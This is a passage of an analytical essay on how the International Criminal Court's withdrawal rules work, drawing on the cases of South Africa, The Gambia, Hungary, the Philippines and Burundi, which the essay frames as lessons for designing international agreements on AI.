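# Obligations that survive withdrawal from the International Criminal Court, and what they suggest for AI agreements

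## How the Court gets its power over a state, and what the treaty says about leaving

The International Criminal Court is a permanent court in The Hague that tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression. The Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty, established the Court, and a state that has joined the treaty (a State Party) may leave on a year's notice. The Philippines left on 17 March 2019. On 12 March 2025, the Philippine authorities arrested Rodrigo Duterte, a former president, and surrendered him to the Court. According to the Court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026), the warrant concerns murders allegedly committed between 1 November 2011 and 16 March 2019, the first and last days of Philippine membership.

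So leaving did not end everything, and which obligations survive is now a practical question. The treaty had 125 parties in September 2026. Two states have left, Burundi in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, and seven more gave notice between June and November 2026. Anyone drafting an international agreement on AI faces a similar problem, since a state that withdrew would keep its chips, models and trained people.

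### The Court and the ways a case begins

States join the Court, but under Article 25 of the treaty it has jurisdiction over natural persons, not states (International Criminal Court, 2021). A state's withdrawal therefore raises two separate questions, which are whether people can still be prosecuted for what they did on its territory or as its nationals, and what the state itself must still do, such as arresting suspects, handing over evidence and paying its share of the budget. People can remain open to prosecution even when the state no longer has to help, and a state that still has duties can ignore them.

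Several bodies make up the Court, and disputes over withdrawal depend partly on which of them counts as "the Court". The Prosecutor heads a separate, independent office that receives information about crimes, investigates and prosecutes. The judges sit in pre-trial, trial and appeals divisions. A Pre-Trial Chamber of one or three judges supervises the early stages, and the Appeals Chamber has five judges. A Registry handles administration. The member states meet every year in an Assembly of States Parties, where each has one vote. The Assembly sets the budget, elects the Prosecutor and takes up complaints that a state has failed to cooperate.

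The Court is also a fallback, because Article 17 bars it from taking a case that a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting. The wording covers members and non-members alike, so a state that has left can still keep a case out of the Court by doing so itself.

Articles 13 to 15 allow an investigation to begin in three ways. A State Party can refer a "situation" to the Prosecutor. A situation is a set of events in which crimes appear to have taken place but the suspects have not yet been identified. The UN Security Council can also refer a situation under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to the peace. Finally, the Prosecutor can act on their own initiative, using information from governments, UN bodies, non-governmental organisations or any other reliable source.

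When the Prosecutor acts without a referral from a state or the Council, a Pre-Trial Chamber must authorise any investigation, and much of the law on withdrawal depends on this extra step. The Prosecutor first conducts a preliminary examination, weighing how serious the information is, and may ask for more or hear witnesses in The Hague before deciding whether there is a reasonable basis for an investigation. Under Article 53, there must be reason to believe that a crime within the Court's jurisdiction took place, a case would have to be admissible, and there must be no substantial reasons to think that an investigation would not serve the interests of justice. If these tests are met, the Prosecutor must ask the Chamber to authorise an investigation, the formal stage that can lead to warrants. If the Chamber refuses, the Prosecutor may make a new request based on new facts. After a referral,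 the Prosecutor can generally open an investigation without asking the judges.

Article 15 sets no deadline for a preliminary examination. According to the Court's appeals judges, the examination of the Philippines began on 8 February 2018, and the Prosecutor did not ask for authorisation to investigate until 24 May 2021. The Philippines gave notice of withdrawal and left between those dates.

### Time, territory and nationality

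Under Article 11, the Court has jurisdiction only over crimes committed on or after 1 July 2002, when the Statute entered into force. For a state that joined later, jurisdiction begins on the day the treaty took effect for that state. Under Article 126, that is the first day of the month after the sixtieth day following the deposit of its ratification. The Philippines deposited its ratification on 30 August 2011, so it became a party on 1 November. Article 11 sets no end date for a state that leaves. The end date must be inferred from Articles 12 and 127, and much of the litigation over withdrawal comes from that gap.

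Under Article 12, a state that becomes a party to the treaty automatically accepts the Court's jurisdiction over the crimes in it. When a State Party or the Prosecutor initiates a case, the Court may act only if the conduct took place on a party's territory or the accused is a party's national. Neither condition applies to cases that the Security Council refers, so leaving the treaty does not protect a state from a Council referral.

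Because either the location of a crime or the nationality of the accused can give the Court jurisdiction, it still has jurisdiction over a soldier from a country that has left who commits a war crime in a country that has stayed. It also has jurisdiction over a national of a remaining party who commits a crime in the country that has left. Aggression is an exception. Under Article 15 bis, the Court has no jurisdiction over aggression committed by a non-party's nationals or on its territory unless the Security Council refers the case.

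Article 12(2) allows the Court to act if one or more of the relevant states "are Parties to this Statute". The present tense leaves open whether a state must be a party at the time of the crime or when the Court takes the matter up. This matters only if a state has left, but then it can decide the whole case. In April 2026 the appeals judges of the International Criminal Court distinguished the existence of jurisdiction, which begins when a state joins, from its exercise, which begins with a referral or with the Prosecutor's own investigation. They held that the state must be a party at the time of exercise, but that Article 127 preserves the Court's power over matters it was already considering.

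A state outside the treaty can also accept the Court's jurisdiction over the crime in question by lodging a declaration with the Registrar under Article 12(3). It must then cooperate without delay or exception. Article 11(2) allows such a declaration to cover crimes committed before the state joined. Nothing in the wording excludes a former member, so a new government could presumably accept jurisdiction over crimes committed after its predecessor withdrew from the treaty.

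### The four effects of Article 127

Article 127 has two paragraphs and four distinct effects.

A State Party withdraws by writing to the UN Secretary-General. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the Secretary-General receives the notification, or later if the state names a later date. The state needs nobody's consent and does not have to give reasons. Until the withdrawal takes effect, the state is still a party in every respect. The Court has jurisdiction over crimes committed in that period, the Prosecutor can open new examinations, other parties can refer situations, and the state still owes contributions as they fall due. Everything in the article's second paragraph runs from the effective date, not the date of the letter, so the Court has at least a year to take up new matters.

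Article 121(6) gives states one faster way to leave. An amendment binds all parties a year after seven-eighths of them (110 of the present 125) have accepted it. A state that did not accept it may withdraw with immediate effect if it gives notice within a year of the amendment's entry into force. Amendments to the crimes themselves do not allow this, because they bind only the states that accept them. A state that withdraws immediately is still subject to Article 127(2).

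**Obligations from the period of membership.** A state that withdraws must still meet the obligations that arose while it was a party, and the treaty expressly includes financial ones. States Parties fund the Court on a scale based on the one for the UN's regular budget. A state that leaves owing two years of contributions still owes them, but it owes nothing for the years after it has left. Under Article 112, a state whose arrears reach two full years' contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. This penalty does not affect a state that has left, because it has already given up its vote.

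**Cooperation.** A state that withdraws must still cooperate in criminal investigations and proceedings that began before its withdrawal took effect, if it had a duty to cooperate in them. The clause sets no time limit, so a state might have to carry out an arrest ten years after leaving, provided the investigation began in time.

**Matters under consideration.** Withdrawal may not "prejudice in any way the continued consideration of any matter" that the Court already had under consideration before the withdrawal took effect. This clause protects the Court's work and, on its face, requires nothing of the departing state. It is also looser than the cooperation clause, because "any matter" is wider than "criminal investigations and proceedings" and a matter can be under consideration before it has formally begun. A central issue in the Duterte appeal was whether a preliminary examination is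 enough, and a majority of the judges held that it is.

A hypothetical case shows how these effects differ. Suppose the Secretary-General receives a state's notice of withdrawal on 1 March 2030, so it leaves on 1 March 2031. The state has not paid its contributions for 2029 and 2030. In November 2030, a Pre-Trial Chamber authorises an investigation into killings in the state's northern province. In January 2031, the Prosecutor opens a preliminary examination into a separate conflict in the south. In June 2031, the state's army carries out a massacre in the capital.

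The state still owes its unpaid contributions. It must also keep helping with the northern investigation, including by arresting suspects whom the Court identifies only after March 2031. The Court may continue its work in the south if a preliminary examination counts as a matter under consideration. But the state can reasonably argue that it owes no help there, because no criminal investigation had begun when it left. The Court has no jurisdiction over the massacre unless the Security Council refers it, the state accepts jurisdiction under Article 12(3), or some of the perpetrators are nationals of a remaining party.

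The southern conflict is the hard case. The Prosecutor could argue that the duty to cooperate arose during membership, so the first sentence of Article 127(2) preserves it regardless of the second. But that reading would make the separate clause on cooperation nearly redundant. The judges who authorised the Burundi investigation in 2017 said that the relationship between the two sentences "may be construed in different ways". The Court's appeals judges later noted that the 2017 chamber did not have to choose between readings because it ruled before Burundi's withdrawal took effect.

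### The general law of treaties and the 1994 draft

Article 70 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets default rules for what survives an exit, which apply unless the parties to a treaty agree otherwise. When a treaty ends, the parties no longer have to perform it, but this does not affect any "right, obligation or legal situation" that they created by carrying it out beforehand (paragraph 1(b)). Paragraph 2 applies the same rules to a single state that withdraws from a multilateral treaty, from the date the withdrawal takes effect.

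The first sentence of Article 127(2) nearly restates that default. A withdrawing state would still owe its unpaid contributions under either text, and the Pre-Trial Chamber in the Duterte case noted the similarity when it interpreted Article 127(2).

The rest of the paragraph goes further than Article 70. The cooperation clause requires future performance, such as an arrest years later, from which Article 70 would free a departing state. The clause on matters under consideration protects an inquiry that may not yet have produced any rights, obligations or legal situations of the kind Article 70 protects. One could argue that a pending preliminary examination is itself a "legal situation", which would narrow the gap between the two texts. But that argument would be a weak basis for a court's decision, and the express words of Article 127 make it unnecessary.

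The Rome text also went further than the draft it grew out of. The *Draft Statute for an International Criminal Court with commentaries* (1994), by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, had an opt-in system. Joining the treaty gave the Court jurisdiction over genocide only. For any other crime, Article 22 required a separate declaration, which a state could limit to particular crimes, particular conduct or a particular period. The same article allowed a state to withdraw an open-ended declaration on six months' notice, but not a fixed-term one before its term ended. Withdrawal did not affect "proceedings already commenced under this Statute".

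Some members of the Commission wanted states to be within the Court's jurisdiction unless they publicly opted out, and one refused to join the consensus, arguing that the opt-in system would "empty the statute of real content". The treaty that states adopted in 1998 moved a long way toward the critics' position. Acceptance became automatic on joining, and the notice period for withdrawal doubled to a year. The treaty also replaced "proceedings already commenced" with the broader "any matter" under consideration, so more of the Court's work survives a withdrawal. The draft had required acceptance from both the state holding the suspect and the state where the crime took place, so either could block the Court. Under Article 12, acceptance by either the state where the crime took place or the accused's state of nationality is enough.

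The draft dealt with acceptance and withdrawal in one article, Article 22. The appeals judges in the Duterte case took this as confirming that the two subjects belong together, and that Article 127 therefore bears on jurisdiction even though it is among the treaty's final clauses. The evidence is somewhat weaker than they suggested, because a state that used draft Article 22 withdrew only its declaration and remained a party to the treaty. The judges argued more convincingly that a rule on when membership ends must affect jurisdiction that depends on membership.

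The International Law Commission decided that "the court" should mean the whole institution, and that the text would name a particular organ where it meant only that organ. This supports counting the Prosecutor's work as consideration "by the Court", but it does not settle the point, because the Commission's commentary also says that judicial powers given to "the court" belong to the judges.

The Court itself settles most disputes about these rules, because Article 119(1) leaves to it any dispute about its judicial functions. Mark Klamberg, in the Case Matrix Network's *Article 119*, cites the legal scholar Roger Clark's list of what that covers, which includes jurisdiction, the preconditions in Article 12 and cooperation. A departing state therefore cannot rule on its own remaining duties. Article 119(2) sends other disputes, presumably including those over unpaid contributions, to negotiation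 and, if they are unresolved after three months, to the Assembly. But it applies only to disputes between States Parties, which excludes a state that has left, and Article 119 names no other forum for collecting what that state owes.

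## Giving notice and taking it back: South Africa, The Gambia and Hungary

Three states have given notice that they were leaving the Court and then taken it back before the one-year notice period ended: The Gambia and South Africa in 2017, and Hungary in 2026. Their membership never stopped, so the rules on surviving obligations never applied to them. Anyone working out what a withdrawing state still owes therefore has to check first whether those who gave the notice had the authority to do so, and whether it still stands.

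International law has few rules on who may give notice. Article 67 of the Vienna Convention requires the withdrawing state to send the other parties a written instrument. If the head of state, head of government or foreign minister has not signed it, the person delivering it may have to show "full powers", a document proving authority to act for the state. The UN Secretary-General receives the notice and keeps the treaty's official record, but neither Article 67 nor the Rome Statute requires him to check whether a parliament agreed. Whether parliament must agree depends on each state's constitution, and many constitutions explain how to join a treaty but not how to leave one.

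### South Africa and the need for Parliament's approval

The Court had issued two warrants for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, over atrocities in the Darfur region. In June 2015 he came to Johannesburg for an African Union summit, and South Africa, as a State Party, had a duty to arrest him. The government let him fly home, although the High Court had ordered the authorities to keep him in the country until it ruled. In March 2016 South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal held that the failure to arrest him was unlawful.

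South Africa gave notice on 19 October 2016. Its statement of reasons, published in the United Nations' *South Africa* (2016), is mostly about al-Bashir. The government said it had faced conflicting duties to arrest him under the Rome Statute, to give him immunity under its agreement to host the summit, and to respect the immunity of sitting heads of state under customary law. It complained that the Statute was unclear about how Article 27, which denies immunity to heads of state, relates to Article 98, which limits the Court's power to request a surrender that would breach another state's immunity. South Africa had also tried Article 97, which lets a state consult the Court about problems with a request, and felt that the judges had turned a diplomatic process into a judicial one. The rest of the statement concerns the Security Council, three of whose five permanent members are outside the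 treaty, and the Court's perceived focus on Africa.

Leaving would not have solved the problem the government described, except perhaps for later visits. The duty to arrest al-Bashir during his 2015 visit arose while South Africa was a member, and in July 2017 the Court's judges found that the country had failed to perform it.

The Democratic Alliance, the main opposition party, challenged the notice, and several civil society groups joined the case. Three judges of the High Court in Pretoria ruled on 22 February 2017. They started from section 231 of the constitution, under which the executive negotiates and signs treaties but a treaty generally binds the country only after both houses of Parliament approve it. The section does not mention withdrawal. The government argued that the executive could give notice by itself because it is responsible for foreign relations. Parliament could decide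 later in the year, the government said, when it would be asked to approve the withdrawal and repeal the 2002 Act that had brought the Statute into South African law.

The judges drew the opposite conclusion from the constitution's silence. They reasoned that the executive has only the powers that the law gives it, and no law gave it the power to end treaties that Parliament had approved. If Parliament decides whether a treaty binds the country, the executive cannot end that commitment alone.

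On the question of timing, the judges compared a notice of withdrawal with the two steps of joining a treaty. The executive can sign a treaty alone because signature usually creates no obligation to perform it, but ratification does, so Parliament has to approve first. The judges treated a notice of withdrawal like ratification because it changes the state's legal position without any further step. Once the Secretary-General has the notice, the obligations end on a fixed date. Parliament therefore had to approve before the executive sent the notice, and approval later in the year could not repair the defect. The judges also saw no reason why the withdrawal could not have waited for Parliament.

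DIPublico's *Unconstitutional and Invalid* compares the ruling with the UK Supreme Court's decision a month earlier on leaving the European Union. Those judges also held that ministers could not trigger an exit without Parliament. The South African ruling was only about procedure and did not prevent the country from leaving if Parliament agreed.

The court ordered the government to rescind the notice, and the government complied, as the Library of Congress (2017) reported. Its letter of 7 March 2017, in the United Nations' *Withdrawal of Notification of Withdrawal*, revokes the notice "with immediate effect" and gives one reason, "to adhere to the said judgement". Nothing in it suggests a change of policy. At the time, a parliamentary committee was still taking public comments on the bill to repeal the 2002 Act, according to Amnesty International's *South Africa* (2017). The government introduced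 another bill to leave the Court in December 2017, but Parliament never passed it. In a later reply to a parliamentary question, published by People's Assembly, the government said it had no current intention of trying again.

The government's letter mattered because the High Court had declared the notice invalid only under South African law. If the government had ignored the order, other states might not have known whether the one-year notice period was still running. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention would not clearly have settled the question. It lets a state rely on a manifest breach of its own fundamental law to escape a treaty it joined improperly, but does not mention improper withdrawal.

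### New governments in The Gambia and Hungary

The Gambia gave notice under President Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled since a coup in 1994. In October 2016 his information minister accused the Court of persecuting Africans while ignoring crimes by Western states. The letter giving notice was dated 8 November, and the Secretary-General received it two days later. On 1 December Jammeh lost a presidential election to Adama Barrow. He refused to leave office until January 2017, when neighbouring states sent in troops.

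Barrow's government took the notice back on 10 February 2017. Its three-sentence letter, in the United Nations' *Gambia* (2017), refers to a "thorough review" of the earlier decision, rescinds the notice with immediate effect, and says that The Gambia "still considers itself as a state party". The legally relevant date is 10 February, though Amnesty International dates the revocation to 16 February, the day the UN circulated the letter.

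Hungary came much closer to leaving. Viktor Orbán's government announced its decision on 3 April 2025, around the time of a visit by the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom the Court wanted for alleged war crimes in Gaza. ICTJ's *Hungary’s Parliament Votes to Remain a Member of the International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the Court and other international organisations criticised Hungary for not arresting him. The government said it was leaving because the Court had become a political body. Parliament approved the withdrawal in May 2025 by 134 votes to 37, with seven abstentions, according to Statement's *Hungary Drops Plan to Leave International Criminal Court* (2026). Hungary gave notice on 2 June 2025, and the withdrawal was due to take effect on 2 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Hungary* (2025).

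Hungary still had to cooperate with the Court during the notice year (RBC-Ukraine, 2026). In July 2025 the Court's judges found that it had breached that duty by failing to arrest Netanyahu.

Orbán then lost the election of 12 April 2026. The next day Péter Magyar, the incoming prime minister, said that Hungary would stay in the Court. The legal steps took much longer because the 2025 parliament had passed an act to end membership, which the new government wanted to repeal. XpatLoop's *New Gov't Reversing Hungary's Withdrawal from International Criminal Court* (2026) describes the government resolutions of 22 May that ordered the repeal bill. The stated reason for the justice minister's bill was the need to hold the perpetrators of the gravest crimes accountable before an international court. Parliament adopted it on 27 May in an exceptional procedure by 133 votes to 37, with five abstentions,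 according to D&T's *Parliament Revokes Hungary's Withdrawal from ICC* (2026). Hungary notified the UN on 29 May, a date that the United Nations' *Hungary* (2026) confirms. The withdrawal would have taken effect four days later.

Hungarian law, rather than the treaty, required most of that procedure. While the outcome was still open, the campaign group No Peace Without Justice (NPWJ, 2026) pointed out that a formal communication to the Secretary-General would be enough to revoke the notice. A government without a cooperative parliament might have had to either miss the deadline or revoke the notice before passing the domestic legislation.

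### Pangilinan v. Cayetano

The Philippine Supreme Court heard almost the same dispute as the South African courts but left the notice in place. The Philippines announced its withdrawal on 15 March 2018 and submitted its notice the next day. Between May and August, opposition senators, a coalition of ICC supporters and the national bar association filed three petitions asking the Supreme Court to order the government to revoke the notice. They argued that the president needed the agreement of two-thirds of the Senate to leave the ICC, just as he would to join it. The court finished hearing arguments in October 2018, having begun in August, and five months remained before the withdrawal took effect. It ruled on 16 March 2021, almost two years after the Philippines had left.

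Justice Marvic Leonen (2021), in *Pangilinan v. Cayetano*, wrote the court's decision. Like the South African constitution, the Philippine one requires legislative approval for joining a treaty and is silent about leaving. Leonen drew partly on the "mirror principle" of the American legal scholar Harold Koh, which holds that leaving an agreement should take as much legislative approval as entering it did. He did not adopt it wholesale, however, and set out three guidelines instead:

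- The president has some leeway to leave a treaty that he or she judges to be contrary to the constitution or a statute, subject to review by the courts.
- The president cannot leave alone if Congress authorised the treaty, or if it later passed a law to implement the treaty and has not repealed that law.
- The president cannot leave alone if the Senate has made its agreement a condition of withdrawal, either when it approved the treaty or in a later resolution.

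The third guideline did little to help the petitioners. One of the senators told the court that the Senate had required its agreement to withdrawal in 17 resolutions approving other treaties. The 2011 resolution on the Rome Statute had no such condition, and a draft resolution to require the Senate's agreement for all withdrawals never came to a vote. The second guideline is harder to apply. The Philippines has a law on crimes against humanity that overlaps with much of the Statute, but Congress passed it in 2009, before the Senate approved the treaty, so it is not obviously an implementing law.

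The court dismissed the petitions on procedural grounds, so the guidelines did not decide the case. It held that the senators had sued too early, since the Senate as a body had not asserted any right to be consulted, and that the other petitioners had shown no direct injury. Its main ground was that the case had been moot since the day it was filed. Leonen wrote that the president had completed an "irreversible act" by delivering the notice. The notice year only determined when the consequences would begin. Because the Statute has no provision for reversing a withdrawal, a court that ordered a reversal would be adding terms to the treaty.

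This holding is the weakest part of the judgment. The case was not moot in 2018, because the government could still have revoked its notice with a letter. The court itself noted that The Gambia and South Africa had both rescinded their notices the year before the Philippines gave its own. By 2021 the Philippine exit was complete, and the court could have found the case moot on that basis alone. Antonio Carpio, a retired justice of the same court, argued that the holding was inconsistent with settled case law, according to UP College of Law's *A Webinar on Understanding the President's Treaty Powers*.

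The South African and Philippine judges agreed that delivering the notice is the decisive act. The court in Pretoria therefore required approval beforehand, while the court in Manila concluded that a court could do nothing afterwards. If the Philippine view is right, the Senate can protect its role only by acting before the notice goes out, and in 2018 it would have had one day between the announcement and the delivery. GMA News reported that the president's spokesman, Harry Roque, took the dismissal to mean that the Senate's agreement was unnecessary, while the Senate's minority leader took the guidelines to confirm that the Senate is the president's partner in leaving treaties as well as in making them.

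The judgment was much less favourable to the government on surviving obligations. Leonen wrote that the one-year notice period did not diminish the ICC's power to continue an inquiry begun while a state was a party. He also wrote that withdrawal does not discharge a state from obligations it incurred as a member, and that the ICC could take up official acts from any time before 17 March 2019. These remarks were not necessary to the result, so their authority as precedent is limited. Still, in them the country's highest court rejected the idea that leaving had ended its existing obligations.

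### Whether a state may revoke its notice

Article 68 of the Vienna Convention provides that a notice or instrument under Articles 65 or 67 "may be revoked at any time before it takes effect". Article 67 covers withdrawals made under a treaty's own exit clause, so Article 68 applies to a notice under Article 127 of the Rome Statute. The Philippines is a party to the Vienna Convention, but Leonen did not cite Article 68 when he wrote that there was no way to retract the country's notice, a point on which the Philippine court relied.

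The rule is a default, so the Rome Statute's silence on revocation is a reason to apply it. An early draft of the rule, written by the International Law Commission in 1963, allowed revocation "unless … the treaty otherwise provides", and the Statute does not. The European Union's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Wightman* (2018), a case about whether the United Kingdom could cancel its notice to leave the EU. The EU treaty did not mention cancellation either. The court held that the United Kingdom could cancel without the other members' consent, and cited Article 68 in support. It required the cancellation to be unequivocal and unconditional, which the South African and Gambian letters clearly were.

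The Vienna Convention binds only its parties, which include Hungary but not South Africa. For states that are not parties, Article 68 applies only to the extent that it reflects customary law, which is less settled for this article than for some others. But the Secretary-General recorded all three revocations of notices under the Rome Statute, and the states concerned remained members. A state that wanted to revoke its notice today would therefore face little risk of being refused on this ground.

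The deadline for revoking a withdrawal is strict. If Hungary had acted on 3 June 2026 instead of 29 May, it would have had to rejoin the treaty. Even if it had deposited its instrument to do so that same day, the Statute's waiting period would have kept it out until 1 September. Crimes in Hungary during those three months would generally have fallen outside the Court's jurisdiction. Revoking in time avoids this gap, but Article 68 does not stop a state from giving notice again the next day, which would start a new one-year notice period.

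### Did the notice year work as a cooling-off period?

One argument for a long notice period is that it gives a government time to reconsider. Five one-year notice periods have now ended, with the state either leaving or revoking its notice.

| State | Notice received | Exit due | Revoked | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 19 October 2016 | 19 October 2017 | 7 March 2017 | A court ordered revocation |
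| Burundi | 27 October 2016 | 27 October 2017 | No | Nothing |
| The Gambia | 10 November 2016 | 10 November 2017 | 10 February 2017 | A new president took office |
| Philippines | 17 March 2018 | 17 March 2019 | No | Nothing |
| Hungary | 2 June 2025 | 2 June 2026 | 29 May 2026 | A new government took office |

None of the governments that gave notice in these cases reconsidered of its own accord. The year's delay gave other people time to act, but that helped only where a court was willing to rule quickly or an election happened to fall within the year. Five cases are few, and the delay may also have discouraged other governments from giving notice at all, which the table cannot show.

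In Hungary, much depended on timing. If Orbán's government had given notice on the day it announced its decision, Hungary would have left on 3 April 2026, nine days before the election. Instead, the government waited two months for parliament to vote first, and the delay was decisive because it meant Hungary was still a member at the election. In South Africa, the High Court ruled about four months after the notice, almost eight months before withdrawal would have taken effect. The Philippine petitioners also went to court before their country's withdrawal took effect, but the judges had not ruled by then, and no national election fell within the notice year.

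Nobody stopped Burundi or the Philippines from withdrawing, and their year of notice mainly gave the Court more time to take up new matters.

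## Which crimes remain within reach: Burundi

The Court's judges authorised an investigation into Burundi on 25 October 2017, two days before Burundi's notice year ended and its withdrawal took effect. Because they acted in time, the judges could avoid the hardest questions about withdrawal, which makes Burundi the simplest case for working out which crimes the Court can still prosecute after a state leaves.

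On 25 April 2015 Burundi's ruling party nominated President Pierre Nkurunziza for a third term, which his opponents considered unconstitutional. Protests began the next day. According to the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 15 of the Rome Statute* (2017), police fired live ammunition at demonstrators, some of whom were throwing stones. After a failed coup in May, the security forces and the Imbonerakure, the ruling party's youth wing, searched neighbourhoods they linked to the opposition. They ordered residents out of their houses, made some kneel or lie in the street, and shot them. They killed dozens and possibly hundreds of civilians in December 2015, after gunmen attacked four military positions. The ICC's *Questions and Answers on the decision to open an investigation regarding Burundi* (2017) gives estimates of at least 1,200 people killed and 413,490 displaced. The judges made these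 findings on the lowest standard of proof in the Statute, a "reasonable basis to believe", and no trial has tested them.

The Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, announced a preliminary examination a year after the protests began. Less than six months later, on 12 October 2016, Burundi's parliament endorsed leaving the Court, according to Vandeginste's *The ICC Burexit*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2004 | The Rome Statute takes effect for Burundi |
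| 26 April 2015 | Protests and police shootings begin |
| 25 April 2016 | The Prosecutor announces a preliminary examination |
| 27 October 2016 | Burundi gives notice of withdrawal |
| 5 September 2017 | The Prosecutor secretly asks the judges to authorise an investigation |
| 25 October 2017 | The judges secretly authorise it |
| 27 October 2017 | Burundi leaves |
| 9 November 2017 | The Court publishes a redacted version of the decision |

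### Fixing the period

The Court's jurisdiction covers the period from the day the treaty took effect for the state to the day before its withdrawal took effect. For Burundi, that is 1 December 2004 to 26 October 2017, according to the ICC's page on the situation. The end date is easy to get slightly wrong. When Burundi left, the Court's spokesman gave it as 27 October, and one legal commentator thought the withdrawal took effect on the 28th.

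An investigation usually has narrower limits than these. Bensouda asked to investigate crimes committed from 26 April 2015 onwards, and the ICC judges authorised an investigation from that day to 26 October 2017. She could include earlier crimes if they also formed part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and she could follow "continuous" crimes past the exit date. Enforced disappearance is the clearest example of a continuous crime. If state agents abducted someone in September 2017 and were still concealing what had happened to them in 2018, the Court could look at the whole period. It generally could not look at a new abduction by the same agents in November 2017.

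The judges allowed the Prosecutor to go beyond the incidents in her request. She may investigate other crimes in the Statute, including war crimes and genocide, and crimes that Burundian nationals committed abroad as part of the same state policy.

A crime can fall within the Court's jurisdiction and still be out of reach in practice. Suppose that soldiers carried out a massacre in 2008 that was unrelated to the later violence. The Court had jurisdiction because Burundi was a member at the time, but the 2017 authorisation does not cover the crime. To investigate it now, the Prosecutor would have to show that the Court could still take up a new matter after Burundi had left.

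### Why the request was secret, and why two days mattered

Bensouda asked the judges to keep her request secret, even from Burundi and the victims. Her main reason was safety. She said the government was targeting people, at home and abroad, who might implicate it. The preliminary examination was already public, but she thought suspects would behave differently if an investigation became a real prospect. The judges agreed that witnesses were in danger and noted that Burundi had refused access to UN investigators.

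Victims normally have a right to address the judges at this stage, and Bensouda argued that she could decide whether to tell them about the request. The judges held that her decision was subject to their review. They also thought that she could have done more to protect witnesses during the preliminary examination. In their view, Burundi lost no rights through the secrecy, because a state has no right to take part until an investigation opens. It then has a month after notification to tell the Prosecutor that it is investigating the crimes itself and to ask her to defer. The judges let Bensouda wait ten working days before notifying Burundi so that she could put protective measures in place, and the Court published the decision just after that period ended.

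Burundi could not have brought its exit date forward even if it had known about the request, so the secrecy did not affect that date. It did matter that the judges ruled before then. They took 50 days, ten of them spent waiting for more information from Bensouda. The table shows what depended on the timing of the ruling.

| Furthest step the Court had taken before the exit | Could an investigation go ahead? | Would Burundi have to cooperate? |
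|---|---|---|
| The Prosecutor had begun a preliminary examination | Lawyers disagreed | Lawyers disagreed, but probably not |
| The Prosecutor had asked for authorisation | Yes, on most views | Probably not |
| The judges had authorised an investigation | Yes | Yes |

If the judges had ruled on 27 October, Burundi would have been in the middle row. Vasiliev (2017), in *Piecing the Withdrawal Puzzle*, considered that possibility three days before the decision became public. He thought the judges could still rule on a request already before them, because it was plainly a matter under consideration. But the investigation would not have begun before the exit, so Burundi would have had no duty to help with it. He accepted that Burundi was unlikely to help in any case, but still thought the duty was valuable because it would let the Court demand cooperation as of right and give it more leverage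 with governments able to put pressure on Burundi.

### What the judges decided

The judges dealt with withdrawal in paragraphs 22 to 26 of their 195-paragraph decision. They distinguished between the Court's jurisdiction over crimes committed before Burundi withdrew and Burundi's obligations afterward.

The judges reasoned that a state in its notice year is still a State Party "for all intents and purposes". Its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction lasts until the withdrawal takes effect, and withdrawing does not undo that acceptance. The Court therefore kept jurisdiction over crimes committed on or before 26 October 2017, including any that Burundian forces committed during the notice year.

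This much is hard to dispute. The judges then added that the *exercise* of that jurisdiction, meaning the investigation and prosecution of those crimes, was "not subject to any time limit". Read literally, this would let a Prosecutor open a first inquiry into Burundi in 2040. The judges offered little support beyond a footnote on Article 29, which says that the Court's crimes have no statute of limitations. But Article 29 only prevents a prosecution from lapsing because the crime is old. It does not settle whether the Court can start a new case after the relevant state has left. The judges did not need to decide that, because the Prosecutor had requested and received authorisation before Burundi left. It would be unwise to rely on the passage now, because the 2026 appeal ruling generally requires the state to be a party when the Court exercises its jurisdiction.

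The judges authorised the investigation on 25 October, so it began before Burundi's withdrawal took effect. They therefore found that Burundi's duty to cooperate continues "for as long as the investigation lasts" and covers any proceedings that result from it.

The judges did not decide how the two sentences of Article 127(2) fit together, or whether a state might therefore have to help with an investigation that opens after it has left. Burundi had to cooperate under either reading.

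Elsewhere in the decision, while discussing witness protection, the judges remarked that States Parties have no obligation to cooperate before an investigation begins. This favours departing states, because if a member owes no help during a preliminary examination, it is hard to see what duty could survive when it leaves at that stage. The best reply is probably that the duty arises when a state joins and only becomes due later, but the judges did not consider that argument.

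### The dispute while the decision was secret

The public did not learn of the investigation until almost two weeks after the exit. On the first Saturday, the government orchestrated a "Bye Bye ICC" march through Bujumbura, which *Burundi and ICC* called premature. Lawyers, meanwhile, were arguing over whether Bensouda had missed her chance to open an investigation.

Alex Whiting, a law professor, had anticipated the problem a year earlier in Just Security's *If Burundi Leaves the Int'l Criminal Court*. He thought "any matter" had to mean more than "investigations and proceedings", and so probably included a preliminary examination. But he noted that a departing state might then not know which inquiries would continue, because the Prosecutor does not have to announce a preliminary examination. The Court would also have jurisdiction over crimes in a state that had no duty to help it. Whiting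 therefore advised Bensouda to open an investigation before Burundi left. She could ask the judges for permission early enough for them to rule, or persuade another member state to refer the situation.

*Burundi*, which Janssens wrote with Amnesty International's international justice team, was more confident. It argued that the Prosecutor could open an investigation at any time after the exit, because nothing in the Statute ends the Court's jurisdiction over crimes committed during membership, and any other reading would encourage states to leave in order to escape it. Janssens also thought that Burundi would probably have to cooperate, and that the Prosecutor should not have to rush to meet a state's exit date. The incentive argument is weaker than it looks, because the Prosecutor already has the notice year to act. A state escapes only if the Court does too little in that year, although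 a year may be short for a complicated situation.

Dov Jacobs and Kevin Jon Heller both thought Bensouda was too late. In *A Dissenting Opinion on the ICC and Burundi* (Opinio Juris, 2017), Heller quoted Jacobs's objection that a preliminary examination can be very informal. It might consist of an investigator in The Hague downloading human rights groups' reports, which seemed a poor reason to override a state's decision to leave. Heller added that such an examination can last for years, as the one on Colombia had for 13.

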